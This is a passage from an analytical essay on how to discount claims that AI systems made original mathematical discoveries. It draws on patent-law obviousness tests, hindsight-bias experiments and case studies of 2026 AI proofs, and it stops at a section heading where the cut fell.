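One of the ten results concerns networks in which every pair of points is joined by a link of one of *k* colours. It shows that the largest network with no single-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially with *k*. Some mathematicians had expected exponential growth, so a hint that they were wrong would have given them several bits of information. The same hint would have given Gowers almost none, because he had worked on the problem long before and concentrated on the right direction.

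He thinks people may still have an advantage in what he calls "nose", the ability to tell early which lines of attack are worth pursuing. This ability would reduce the 2ᵏ in his formula. Suppose a proof depends on 20 yes-or-no choices, which give about a million combinations. A mathematician who can tell in advance how to make ten of those choices has 1,024 combinations left to try. A model that lacks this ability needs about a thousand times as many attempts, though it may be fast enough to make them.

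Gowers says he would be confident that models had overcome this weakness if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem did. The problem, which generalises the card game Set, is to find the largest number of cards one can lay out without a matching group of three. In the ordinary game, the answer is 20 of the 81 cards. The solution greatly improved on the previous bounds for larger versions, used a method unlike anything Gowers had considered, and led to a flurry of new work. The published proof is only a few pages long, which illustrates why surprise has to count as well as length.

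His standard depends on what surprises one expert, and he points out that an idea that looks original may be somewhere in the model's training data. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* dates his post to 12 August. The pattern he described has since weakened, as the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude in November, is a general statement and not an example.

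### A controlled test

So far, experts have estimated the number of missing hints after reading the solution. A controlled test would use experts who had not seen the solution. Such a test is no longer possible for the unit distance problem, because the result was so widely reported. It would need a problem whose solution is still secret, like the First Proof questions.

The organisers would also have to avoid tailoring the hints to the answer. They could ask people who do not know the solution to write a hint book and assign each hint a code length before anyone chooses the problems. Someone who knows the solution would then pick hints from the book. The organisers should also choose the participants without using the solution, for example by inviting people who had published on the problem.

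The researchers would then randomly assign participants to receive no hints, one hint or several, all with the same time limit and access to earlier papers. Another group should learn only that the problem has a solution, because any hint reveals that much. One more group could receive a plausible but unhelpful hint, to show how much time experts lose on wrong ones.

The results would give each hint a measured value. If 5 per cent of experts succeeded without a hint and 40 per cent with it, the hint would make success eight times as likely, so it would be worth three bits. But with 20 people in each group, one success without the hint is consistent with a true success rate between about 0.1 and 25 per cent. Few specialties have enough experts to narrow that range much, and those experts would have to give up weeks of work.

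Hints would be much easier to test on language models than on experts. A model whose training ended before May 2026 could attempt the unit distance problem hundreds of times without internet access, with different combinations of Gowers's three hints. Gowers suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models partly shielded from the mathematical literature, to see what the solved problems have in common. Testing hints this way would measure their value to models, which may differ from their value to people. For example, models were apparently less likely than people to treat Erdős's conjecture as true, so the first hint would probably help them less.

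Testing his hunch about Guth and Katz would be harder, because it would require a model that was good enough at mathematics to use the hints but had not been trained on anything about their proof, which has been public since 2010.

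## What patent law asks about a skilled person

Hundreds of thousands of times a year, patent offices decide how close an invention was to what people already knew, and they must do so without running trials on experts. To be patented, an invention must be new, and it must not have been obvious, on the date of the application, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. The law supposes that this person knows all the relevant *prior art*, meaning whatever was already public. The American judge Giles Rich pictured the inventor in a workshop with the earlier documents hanging on the walls.

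An obvious invention is therefore one with a small content gap, measured against an ordinary worker rather than the best expert. The reason for the rule has more to do with the expected wait. Lunney and Johnson (2012) explain in *Not So Obvious after All* that patents are meant for inventions that nobody would have devised or disclosed without the prospect of a patent. If someone else would soon have made the invention anyway, the public gains little by granting a monopoly on it. A small gap can still come with a long wait, since an easy step in a neglected field may go untaken for decades, but the courts' tests concentrate on the gap.

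### The American test

The basic test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966). A court establishes what the prior art contained, how the invention differs from it, and what level of skill was ordinary in the field. It then decides whether someone with that level of skill would have found the differences obvious. It may also consider indirect evidence, such as other people's failures to solve the problem.

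William Graham patented an improved plough for rocky soil. His lawyers argued that it worked better because he had swapped the positions of two parts, which let the plough's shank flex along its whole length. The court replied that anyone who knew this flexing was useful would immediately see that they should swap the parts. As Lunney and Johnson point out, this used Graham's own insight against him. In terms of Gowers's measure, the court gave its imaginary worker a hint and then judged the remaining work easy.

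Lower courts later tried to prevent such reasoning by requiring some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine earlier documents. The Supreme Court relaxed that requirement in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007). Teleflex held rights to an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor mounted on a fixed pivot. An earlier patent, Asano, already described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and other documents showed that a fixed pivot was a good place for a sensor. Teleflex argued that a designer would have ignored Asano because it dealt with a different problem. The court disagreed, reasoning that a skilled person is "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton" (quoted in *Nonobviousness in the Twenty-First Century*).

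An American court still needs a reason for someone to have combined the documents, but that reason can now come from common sense or the demands of the market. The case also shows how much the outcome depends on the search, because the patent office had not seen Asano, or any other adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, when it granted the patent.

Neither decision explains how big a step has to be before it stops being obvious. Mandel, in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, notes that Congress and the courts have never defined the word. The threshold has moved a long way in practice. Among cases that patent holders lost, Lunney and Johnson found that obviousness was the reason in about 65 per cent between the 1940s and 1982, under 5 per cent in 2005, and nearly 20 per cent after *KSR*.

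### The European test, applied to a fishing lure

The European Patent Office uses a more detailed procedure, the *problem-solution approach*, which EPO's *Inventive step* divides into three stages. A simple example uses invented earlier documents and a real American patent for a soft plastic fishing lure with salt mixed into the plastic.

1. The examiner picks the closest prior art, a single document that makes the most promising starting point. Suppose it describes a plastic lure coated with salt.
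2. She works out the *objective technical problem*. The new lure differs in having the salt inside the plastic, and the effect is that the taste lasts longer in water. The problem is therefore how to make the taste last. "How to get salt into the plastic" would give away the answer.
3. She asks whether the skilled person, starting from the coated lure and facing that problem, would have arrived at the invention. Suppose a second document describes a lure with fish oil mixed into the plastic, so that it seeps out slowly. An angler's supplier would probably have read it and tried the same with salt, so the invention is obvious.

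Suppose a third document warns that grains of salt make soft plastic tear. The skilled person still *could* have mixed salt into the plastic, but probably *would* not have. The EPO's *Could-would approach* requires examiners to make this distinction, so they can't reject an invention merely because a skilled person could have made it.

The procedure is clearer than the American one, but the examiner still relies on hindsight. She can choose the closest document only because she has seen the invention, and she derives the problem from what the invention achieves. The inventor had to start without knowing which of the documents on the wall mattered, and perhaps without having noticed that a taste that washes off was a problem.

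The four American judges who considered whether the real lure was obvious split evenly. A district judge found that it was, and an appeals court reversed him by two votes to one.

### Need, failure and coincidence

Judges know that inventions look easier in hindsight, so they also weigh evidence about what other people did. Lunney and Johnson describe an 1897 case about sewing machine bearings. The court admitted that the improvement now seemed very simple, but it upheld the patent. None of the industry's many skilled mechanics had thought of the improvement in 20 years, and one manufacturer had since used it in more than nine million machines.

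A long-felt need is weaker evidence of non-obviousness than it sounds, because people can want something for decades without anyone trying to make it. A necessary part may also have been missing. Suppose a cheap sensor goes on sale in March, and in April someone uses it to meet a need that drivers have had since the 1950s. The long wait shows that the sensor was hard to make, but not that it was hard to think of using it this way.

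Failed attempts are better evidence, if those who failed were competent, knew the prior art and tried seriously. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each team had a one in five chance of success, two teams would both fail 64 per cent of the time, but ten would all fail only 11 per cent of the time. Attempts that ended before an important document appeared show little about how hard the problem was on the application date. Evidence of failures is usually presented in court by the patent holder, who has every reason to look for them.

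Near-simultaneous invention is a sign that the step was obvious, but it can mislead when both inventors were exceptional. Darwin and Wallace reached natural selection independently, but this hardly shows that an ordinary naturalist would have. Two inventors may also have acted on the same unpublished tip, which the skilled person would not have had.

Courts forbid hindsight when judging whether an invention was obvious, yet they readily consider its later commercial success, which may result more from advertising than from ingenuity.

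### Experiments on hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began the experimental study of hindsight bias in the 1970s. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes his best-known design, in which students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Four groups each heard a different ending, and a fifth heard none. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been beforehand. Each group that had heard an ending rated it substantially more likely than the other groups did.

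Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) also found that learning the outcome changed which facts in the account people thought were relevant. This result matters even more for judging a literature, because someone who has read a proof may see an old paper as an obvious forerunner when, a week earlier, it was one of thousands of papers on loosely related subjects.

In a second study from 1975, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of different outcomes of President Nixon's forthcoming trips abroad, as Bernstein and colleagues (2016) recount in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the outcomes they believed had happened. An expert who says "I would have thought of that" may therefore sincerely believe it but be wrong.

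Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. But the case for the bias rests on more than these experiments, and a 1991 review could already draw on more than 120 studies.

Gregory Mandel, a law professor, tested for hindsight bias in judgments about patents. He gave law students a short account of a problem and the prior art, based on real lawsuits. Some of them also read a sentence that revealed the invention. In one case, the problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual lessons, and the invention was a ball with finger positions marked on it. In his first study, 24 per cent of the students who had not seen the answer thought a solution would be obvious, compared with 76 per cent of those who had. When he pooled this with a second,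 identical study, the figures were 34 and 71 per cent. In the other case, the invention was a salted fishing lure, and 23 per cent of the students who had not seen the answer thought a solution would be obvious. The figure for those who had seen it was 54 per cent according to Mandel's later account, but 59 per cent according to Lunney and Johnson.

Judging what another person would find obvious is hard even without hindsight. Mandel describes an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of famous tunes and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised only 3 per cent. The tappers could hear the melody in their heads. Someone who has understood a solution is in much the same position when judging whether others would find it obvious.

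### Which safeguards worked

Most of the obvious remedies for hindsight bias have failed. In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), Mandel reports that the bias survived a warning to jurors, the *Graham* questions, the requirement of a suggestion in the prior art, and indirect evidence of the kind courts rely on. Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* describes a negligence experiment with a similar result. In it, 24 per cent of people thought a city should pay someone to tend a bridge in case of floods. After a flood, about 57 per cent thought it should have done so, and warning them about hindsight made no significant difference.

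*Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (Zura, 2006) reports that judges were as prone to hindsight bias as jurors, and patent examiners only slightly less so. Training may therefore help a little. Zura also reports that a lawyer's appeal to jurors not to be "Monday morning quarterbacks" significantly reduced the bias in a commercial case but did not work for obviousness.

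The timing of a warning about hindsight may matter. JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight* recommends warning jurors before they hear the case, and researchers who tried this on 132 mock jurors got promising results. An early warning makes sense because by the end of a trial jurors have already built the outcome into their understanding of the events. The surest safeguard is to ask people who do not know the answer, as Mandel did with half of his students, but patent offices can rarely do this because the application describes the invention.

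Lunney and Johnson doubt that Mandel measured a bias. He asked the two groups different questions: one was asked whether *a* solution would be obvious, the other whether *this* solution was. More fundamentally, a bias is a departure from the right answer, and nobody knows what share of people should have called the baseball obvious. Law students who know nothing about a field may overestimate how hard its problems are, in which case seeing the answer would partly correct for their ignorance.

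To explore this, they ran their own survey about a cheap toothbrush that cleans as well as floss:

| What the students received | Judged the solution obvious |
|---|---|
| The problem and the prior art | 48% |
| The same, plus the patented solution | 70% |
| The same, plus four possible solutions, one of them patented | 38% |
| The same four, after writing down their own ideas | 58% |

The drop from 70 to 38 per cent suggests that showing the right answer among plausible wrong ones is a useful safeguard. Lunney and Johnson put more weight on the last row. They argue that students who had worked on the problem were closer to skilled workers, and that their 58 per cent is statistically indistinguishable from the 70 per cent among students who had only seen the answer. But with groups of about fifty, it is also indistinguishable from the 48 per cent among those who had not seen it, and we can't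 tell from the survey which group was right.

Their general point is still good, and it applies to most methods for judging an existing literature. People's opinions can differ by 50 percentage points depending on whether they know the answer. Both sets of opinions can't be accurate, but the opinions alone don't show how obvious the solution was. It is more informative to see whether people find the solution themselves. In the last group, 37 of the 50 students wrote down an idea of their own, and the share of those ideas that matched the patented toothbrush would be better evidence than anyone's view of whether it was obvious.

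### When the skilled person has an AI system

European examiners assume that the person of ordinary skill has the normal equipment of the field and can do routine experiments with it. By the same logic, once most engineers in a field use an AI system, the skilled person should have one too, and some inventions that would once have deserved patents will be obvious.

In April 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for public comments on how the availability of AI should affect the level of ordinary skill, whether the "person" must be human, and whether text that an AI system produces without human involvement counts as prior art. The last question matters because a program could publish millions of unread descriptions of possible compounds or devices. The consultation did not change the law. In November 2025 the office issued guidance on who counts as the inventor, which treats AI systems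 as tools that human inventors use. The guidance does not address what counts as obvious.

In *Everything Is Obvious*, Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences, expects that as inventive machines improve, they will keep raising the standard for non-obviousness until innovative work in general becomes obvious and patents in their present form end. His argument assumes that the law will keep updating the tools a skilled person is presumed to have, which it may be slow to do.

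An examiner could also give an AI model the problem and the prior art and see whether it produces the invention, which would replace some of the guesswork in asking a judge to imagine a skilled person. Unlike the judge, the model wouldn't need to have seen the answer. But someone who has seen it would still have to write the prompt, and could give part of it away. For the lure, the prompt "make the taste last longer" would already reveal which property to improve.

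The distinction between *could* and *would* matters here. A skilled person with a model that proposes the invention in most runs would probably have reached it. If the invention is one of 10,000 suggestions, she could have reached it, but only by testing many of the others. *KSR* allows a court to call an invention obvious when there were only a few predictable options, but the number that counts as "a few" may grow if AI systems also make testing cheap.

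Another difficulty is that obviousness is judged as of the filing date, while lawsuits often come years later. Karshtedt (2021), in *Nonobviousness*, stresses the danger of hindsight in such late decisions. Testing obviousness with software raises a similar problem. A model trained after the application was published may have the invention in its training data, and a better model may succeed where the tools available at filing would have failed. A fair test would need a model that was in ordinary use on the filing date, so patent offices would have to keep old models running for as long as the patents last.

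### A certificate that AI could not prove it

Mathematics referees, much like patent examiners, ask whether a result would have been obvious to a skilled person. On 8 August 2026 the blog post *Using ai to certify novelty* suggested that authors could state that AI had been unable to prove their results, and share a conversation with the model as evidence. The post connects this with its author's older idea that a work is banal if it has low Kolmogorov complexity given everything else that exists. Nobody can compute that complexity, but a language model's failure to prove a result might serve as a practical substitute.

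The certificate would take little effort to produce, and it would reverse the usual burden because authors would have to show that their result was not easy. However, a single conversation is poor evidence because the author chooses which one to share. If a model proves a theorem in nine runs out of ten, an author who runs it ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one failure to attach to the paper. An author can also make failure more likely by writing a vague prompt or picking a weak model. A more convincing certificate would include the model's name, the exact prompt, the budget and a report of every attempt, and preferably somebody else would make the attempts.

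Even a genuine failure to prove a result shows only that the result was hard for the model, not that it was new. An author who unknowingly repeated an obscure theorem could get a certificate if the model had not read the original and could not prove the theorem. A new and useful theorem could fail to get one because its proof is short.

The post also suggests using language models as compressors, as some researchers use ZIP files to approximate Kolmogorov complexity. The estimate would then not depend on one success or failure. But a compressor measures the wording as well as the ideas, so a routine proof in an eccentric style might look more original than a brilliant one in textbook prose.

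The standard also changes with every new model. Four of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested failed on Erdős Problem 126, but GPT-6 Astra then proved the new bound in every attempt. If a mathematician had proved the bound first, she could have attached the four failures to her paper as a certificate that looked strong. She could not have obtained that certificate with GPT-6 Astra, even though the literature on the problem had not changed and the content gap was therefore the same for a human reader.

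A certificate with a date and a model's name remains true, just as a patent does not lapse because its invention later becomes easy, but it can't be compared with a certificate from another year. Testing old papers again on each new model doesn't reliably solve this, because the proof may be in the training data of any model trained after the paper came out. The fair time to test a result is before publication, so a referee in 2028 will usually be unable to find out how the models of 2028 would have done on a paper from 2026.

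## How far to discount a claim of AI originality

A headline about an original AI discovery usually combines three claims: that the result is new, that the idea behind it is new, and that nobody else would have found it soon. Any of these can be true without the others. The AI's proof for Erdős Problem 281 was new, although the answer already followed from published theorems. The two proofs about unclonable encryption established a new result, but the second team was only three hours behind the first. Discounting each claim separately is therefore better than looking for one overall figure.

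| Claim | Evidence to collect | Form of the discount |
|---|---|---|
| The result is new | Literature searches, questions to specialists | The probability that someone had already published it |
| The idea is new | The published source of each main step, and the hints an expert would need for the rest | The steps that have a published source |
| Nobody else would have found it soon | Independent discoveries, attempts per year, reruns with other models | The number of years until someone else would have found it |

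Citation measures help mainly with the middle row, by suggesting sources to check.

A search that finds no earlier solution doesn't prove that a result is new. GPT-5's search in October 2025 caught at most about 71 per cent of the published solutions available. If an obscure problem had an even chance of having been solved already, and a search of that quality finds nothing, the chance that an earlier solution exists falls from 50 to 22 per cent. For a famous problem with a starting chance of only 2 per cent, it falls to 0.6 per cent. Gowers (2026) recalls in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that people could at first laugh off AI solutions because so many were already in print. AI systems now solve famous problems, so this discount is often small, and most of the argument is about the other two claims.

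Judging whether an idea is new requires first finding it in the proof, and AI systems can make that hard. Henry Yuen complains about this in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, his post on one of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The paper spends a long time on routine preparation, then introduces what he considers the crux without emphasis. He asks to hear from experts who find the calculations familiar, a sensible way to start looking for a source.

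### What developers need to disclose

Tao lists information that announcements leave out, such as the number of attempts and the amount of human help. Adamczewski and Bloom add a comparison between models to that list. Developers rarely run different models on the same problems, so nobody knows when AI systems first became able to prove a given result.

OpenAI's August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, explains that the model produced the arguments and that people helped turn them into manuscripts. But it calls the ten results "a selection" and does not give the number of problems the model tried.

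The announced cost of roughly $2,000 seems to cover only the successful runs, which can make discoveries look much cheaper than they are. In the FrontierMath Erdős test, GPT-6 Astra's two successful runs cost $465 in total, but the whole run on 68 conjectures cost roughly $20,000, about 43 times as much. Without a count of the failures in August, nobody can say whether the ratio was similar then.

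Human guidance matters because a prompt can contain part of the solution. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the hundreds of results it released in October came from one prompt to one agent. That rules out step-by-step coaching for those results, but even one prompt can contain a useful hint, such as "look for a counterexample", so developers should publish the exact wording.

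A rumour can also be a hint, like the one that prompted OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI also adopted the method that he and Levent Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies this, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports. If he is right, OpenAI had far more help than encouragement to try the problem.

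Sources may also come to light after publication. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the protocols OpenAI set up for revising the papers in its October release and their citations. Any discount on the ideas should also be dated, because a newly found source could change it.

### How many years early

The third claim is about the expected wait, 1/(*np*) years. The figures below are invented to illustrate how this can differ from difficulty.

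| | Neglected easy problem | Crowded hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year, *n* | 0.05 | 50 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds, *p* | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Surprisal of a success | 2.3 bits | 10.0 bits |
| Expected wait | 100 years | 20 years |

Solving the crowded problem takes much more ingenuity from an AI system, but solving the neglected one brings the discovery forward by 100 years instead of 20. The extra 80 years are valuable only if someone needs the result, and people often neglect a problem because they don't need it solved.

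These waits assume that only people are trying. If AI systems are trying as well, the two rates add up:

expected wait = 1 / (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂) years

where *n*₁ and *p*₁ describe people's attempts and *n*₂ and *p*₂ describe those of AI systems. Suppose hobbyists run models on each problem ten times a year, and that a run succeeds with probability 0.3 on the neglected problem and 0.0005 on the crowded one. The wait for the neglected problem falls from 100 years to four months, while the wait for the crowded one falls only from 20 years to 18.

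AI may have brought a discovery forward by a century even if the particular run that found it brought it forward by four months. Anyone who says that nobody else would have found a result soon should specify whether they mean people working without AI, other users of the same model, or rival companies.

*p* is hard to guess, but past failures give some information about it. Suppose a problem has stayed open for *T* years and the yearly chance of a solution was constant. An expected wait shorter than *T*/3 is then unlikely, because a problem with such a short expected wait would stay open for *T* years less than 5 per cent of the time. *T* should start when the last necessary ingredient appeared in print. If someone posed a problem 60 years ago but the solution needs a theorem published only six years ago, the record is compatible with an expected wait of two years.

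Even this can overstate the difficulty if everyone who tried made the same mistake.

### Erdős Problem 1196

That seems to have happened with Erdős Problem 1196, which Liam Price solved in April 2026 with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem concerns *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another. Erdős scored each such set by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every number *a* in it. He, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the numbers are large, the score can be at most slightly above 1. The best earlier bound, which Jared Lichtman published in 2023, was about 40 per cent too high, according to heise's *Creative solution*.

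The AI's proof follows random paths that start at a large number and remove prime factors. A path from 30 might go to 15, then 5, then 1. Each number on a path divides the one before it, so a path can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of a path containing each member therefore add up to at most 1. For example, if each step from 30 removes a random prime, the path has a one in three chance of containing each of 6, 10 and 15, and these chances add up to exactly 1. Roughly speaking, the proof uses probabilities chosen to match the terms in Erdős's score.

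Mathematicians have long used this kind of argument for families of sets in which no set contains another. But the people who worked on problem 1196 had all first translated it from whole numbers into a continuous version, where the argument is harder to see. The AI runs stayed with whole numbers. Tao said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem may have been easier than anyone expected.

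The claim that the result is new needs almost no discount. Lichtman, a leading specialist, had tried to prove it and got stuck, so he would very probably have known if a proof already existed. The claim that the idea is new needs a larger discount, because the main formula was well known in neighbouring fields. The AI's remaining contribution is the decision to use the formula here, along with a link between whole numbers and Markov processes that Tao thinks is closer than earlier papers had made explicit.

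The wait for a solution depends on how often people would have tried a different first step. Suppose they made two serious attempts a year, one in 50 attempts began with whole numbers, and half of those succeeded. The expected wait would be 1 / (2 × 0.02 × 0.5), or 50 years. If half of all attempts had begun with whole numbers, the expected wait would have been two years. When people all start the same way, their failures together count as little more than one failure.

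For other users of GPT-5.4 Pro, the wait was probably much shorter. Price did not know what the problem was and was trying Erdős problems on an idle afternoon, as other hobbyists were. Tao's remark that the AI runs "consistently" stayed with whole numbers also suggests that the model readily produces this opening. Without Price, someone else would probably have got the proof within months.

Tao also warned of survivor bias, since people run thousands of copies of these models on Erdős problems and report only the successes. That bias is a good reason to doubt that the model can usually solve such problems, but it does not make the successful proof less original.

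Price's single prompt did not produce a finished paper either. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to make sense of it. He and Tao then shortened it to bring out the main idea. The model should be credited with finding the argument, and Lichtman and Tao with much of the work of making it understandable.

### The non-sofic group

Groups are basic objects in algebra. The rotations of a cube form a group, for instance, because one can combine any two of them and undo any one. Mathematicians call a group *sofic* if they can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table, as closely as they like, by shuffles of a finite set. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for more than 25 years nobody knew whether every group was sofic. One of OpenAI's ten August results was an example of a group that is not sofic.

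The proof relies on two published theorems, as the Hungarian research network HUN-REN (2026) explains. Gábor Kun had shown that for certain rigid groups, any approximating network splits into highly connected pieces after a small change. Kun and Andreas Thom had then shown that a good approximation on a single piece severely restricts any other group that commutes with the first. The AI found a way to match up the pieces and extract one to which the second theorem applies. It then chose a group that violates the restriction.

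OpenAI had said that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The two papers date from 2016 and 2019, and Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge argued that they show the field had not stalled. OpenAI later changed the wording, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The announcement was mainly at fault here, since the manuscript named both theorems as its main inputs.

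That article's title refers to a more serious complaint, about the result on packing spheres in many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that the paper presented an argument from a 2016 paper by him and a collaborator as original, and that this points to research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

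The claim that the idea behind the non-sofic group was original should be discounted considerably, but not entirely. Thom called the key step "creative and at the same time elementary". The hint to look for a non-sofic group would have helped little, because several experts had already proposed ways to build one, and Gowers doubts that many strongly believed all groups were sofic.

The claim about the wait needs a larger discount than the age of the problem suggests. An expected wait of less than nine years looks unlikely if we count from 1999, but the record is compatible with one of little more than two years if we count from 2019, when the second theorem appeared. Experts built on the proof quickly. MathWorld lists two results from 2026, Kun and Thom's stronger version of part of the argument and Fournier-Facio's non-sofic group with further properties. Because these experts had already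 seen the proof, their speed shows that the method was easy to extend but doesn't show that it was easy to find.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the squared change in the value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

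*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

in which the fourth bit has an influence of 0.25 and the others have 0.02 or less. The conjecture is that some bit must always have at least a certain influence, which depends on how much the value varies and on the polynomial's degree but not on the number of bits. If so, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

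Physical Superintelligence, a startup, ran a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system and had a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day. The company credits ideas from Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer, and others. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) organise the argument into four main steps and connect each to earlier literature. For example, they compare one step with a conjecture by Lovett and Zhang and another with a lemma by Reimer.

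These four researchers are well placed to judge, because in August 2026 they had proved the conjecture's prediction about quantum computers in a special case. They told PSI that the proof both uses and extends several lines of work, and that everything comes together "in a rather magical way". The idea's reliance on so much earlier work is a reason to discount its originality, but the extensions and the way they fit together seem to be new.

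People would probably have proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture eventually without AI, and Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks it very likely that some more years would have been enough. Some specialists and graduate students had built whole research programmes around the conjecture. If the chance of a solution was constant, the 17 years it stayed open make an expected wait of less than six years unlikely. But people had proved further special cases as recently as that August, so the chance may have been rising. A rough guess that fits this evidence is an expected wait of five to fifteen years.

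It is harder to say how close other AI companies were. Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October results, and assumed the company had tried it. If it had, its failure suggests that no rival was about to find a proof. A published list of failed attempts would show whether OpenAI had tried.

### Navier–Stokes and matrix multiplication

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed an earlier strategy of building a breakdown from an infinite series of layers, each harmless by itself. By 2023 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had used this strategy on a version of the equations without viscosity. But the prize problem requires a smooth outside force, and the force in their solution was not smooth. OpenAI's agents and the rival team of Alpöge and Buckmaster both made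 the force smooth.

Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The claim that the idea was original therefore needs a large discount, but the last step was not necessarily easy. The two men knew the strategy better than anyone and had not completed it, and Córdoba said that a full solution would be "a big surprise for us". OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing to find one.

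The matrix multiplication result is almost the opposite case, because it is easier to say how surprising it was than where it came from. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^ω steps, and OpenAI proved in October and November 2026 that ω is exactly 9/4. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that ω was 2. A specialist who gave that answer a 90 per cent chance would have gained 3.3 bits from learning that it was wrong. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had not expected proving ω greater than 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

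His reaction suggests that people working without AI could have expected to wait a very long time for a proof, but it does not show how much of the proof uses published ideas. The discount on the idea should stay blank until specialists have traced the main steps. Guessing it from earlier AI results would mean assuming that all AI proofs are alike.

Another AI company's system may find the same result very soon, even when people would have taken much longer. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of Leslie Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which implies that no formula-like program of reasonable size can compute a quantity called the permanent. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The two proofs give different bounds, and Anthropic's is stronger, so one is probably not a copy of the other. If OpenAI already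 had its proof that morning, which the release date alone doesn't show, the conjecture would have been proved at about the same time without Anthropic.

### The same discount for people

Most human discoveries also combine known ideas. Einstein took the mathematics of general relativity from Ricci and Levi-Civita. The four mathematicians who disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers borrowed a technique from an AI's proof. Nearly every paper in a mathematics journal uses published theorems, so using them doesn't by itself make an AI's proof unoriginal.

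The content gap depends on the proof and the prior literature, not on who wrote the proof. A critic who discounts the originality of the non-sofic group result because two theorems were already in print should apply the same discount to a person who had combined them. The result stunned Fournier-Facio until he read it as he would a human's paper, and then he found it less novel than it had first appeared. He was applying the ordinary standard of his field, which is stricter than the one people apply when they are amazed that a machine can do mathematics at all.

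The same rule can still lead to different conclusions about people and AI systems, because an AI system has read so much more. Suppose a step in a new proof matches one in an obscure paper. Assume, for illustration, that a solver who has read the paper would produce the step half the time, and one who has not would produce it 5 per cent of the time. Assume also that, before the match is considered, a person has a 5 per cent chance of having read the paper and an AI system has a 95 per cent chance. The match raises those chances to about 34 per cent for the person and 99 per cent for the AI system.

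| | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Has read the paper and produces the step | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| Has not read it and produces the step | 4.75% | 0.25% |
| Chance that a solver who produced the step had read the paper | 34% | 99% |

It is reasonable to presume that the person found the step independently, but not that the AI did. This difference affects how much credit the solver deserves, but not how close the literature was to the solution. Even if the AI had read the paper, it may not have relied on it.

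Some people discount claims of AI originality further because AI systems make many more attempts than any one person. One success in 1,000 runs is weak evidence of a model's skill, but the failures also count when 1,000 mathematicians try a problem and one succeeds. People usually credit that mathematician with insight and forget the other 999, and mathematicians publish their failures no more often than AI companies do.

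A blind comparison would show whether experts apply the same standard to AI and human proofs. First Proof, which tests AI systems on unpublished theorems, already has most of what this would need. In its second round, 30 referees graded 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing which system wrote each one, and they assessed novelty and citations as well as correctness. The people who contributed the problems had their own proofs, which the organisers could mix in with the AI submissions. AI-written proofs are often easy to recognise, so the organisers would first need to rewrite everything in one style. If referees rated an argument as less original when they believed an AI had written it, the difference would measure their bias.

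### When "it was all in the literature" can be wrong

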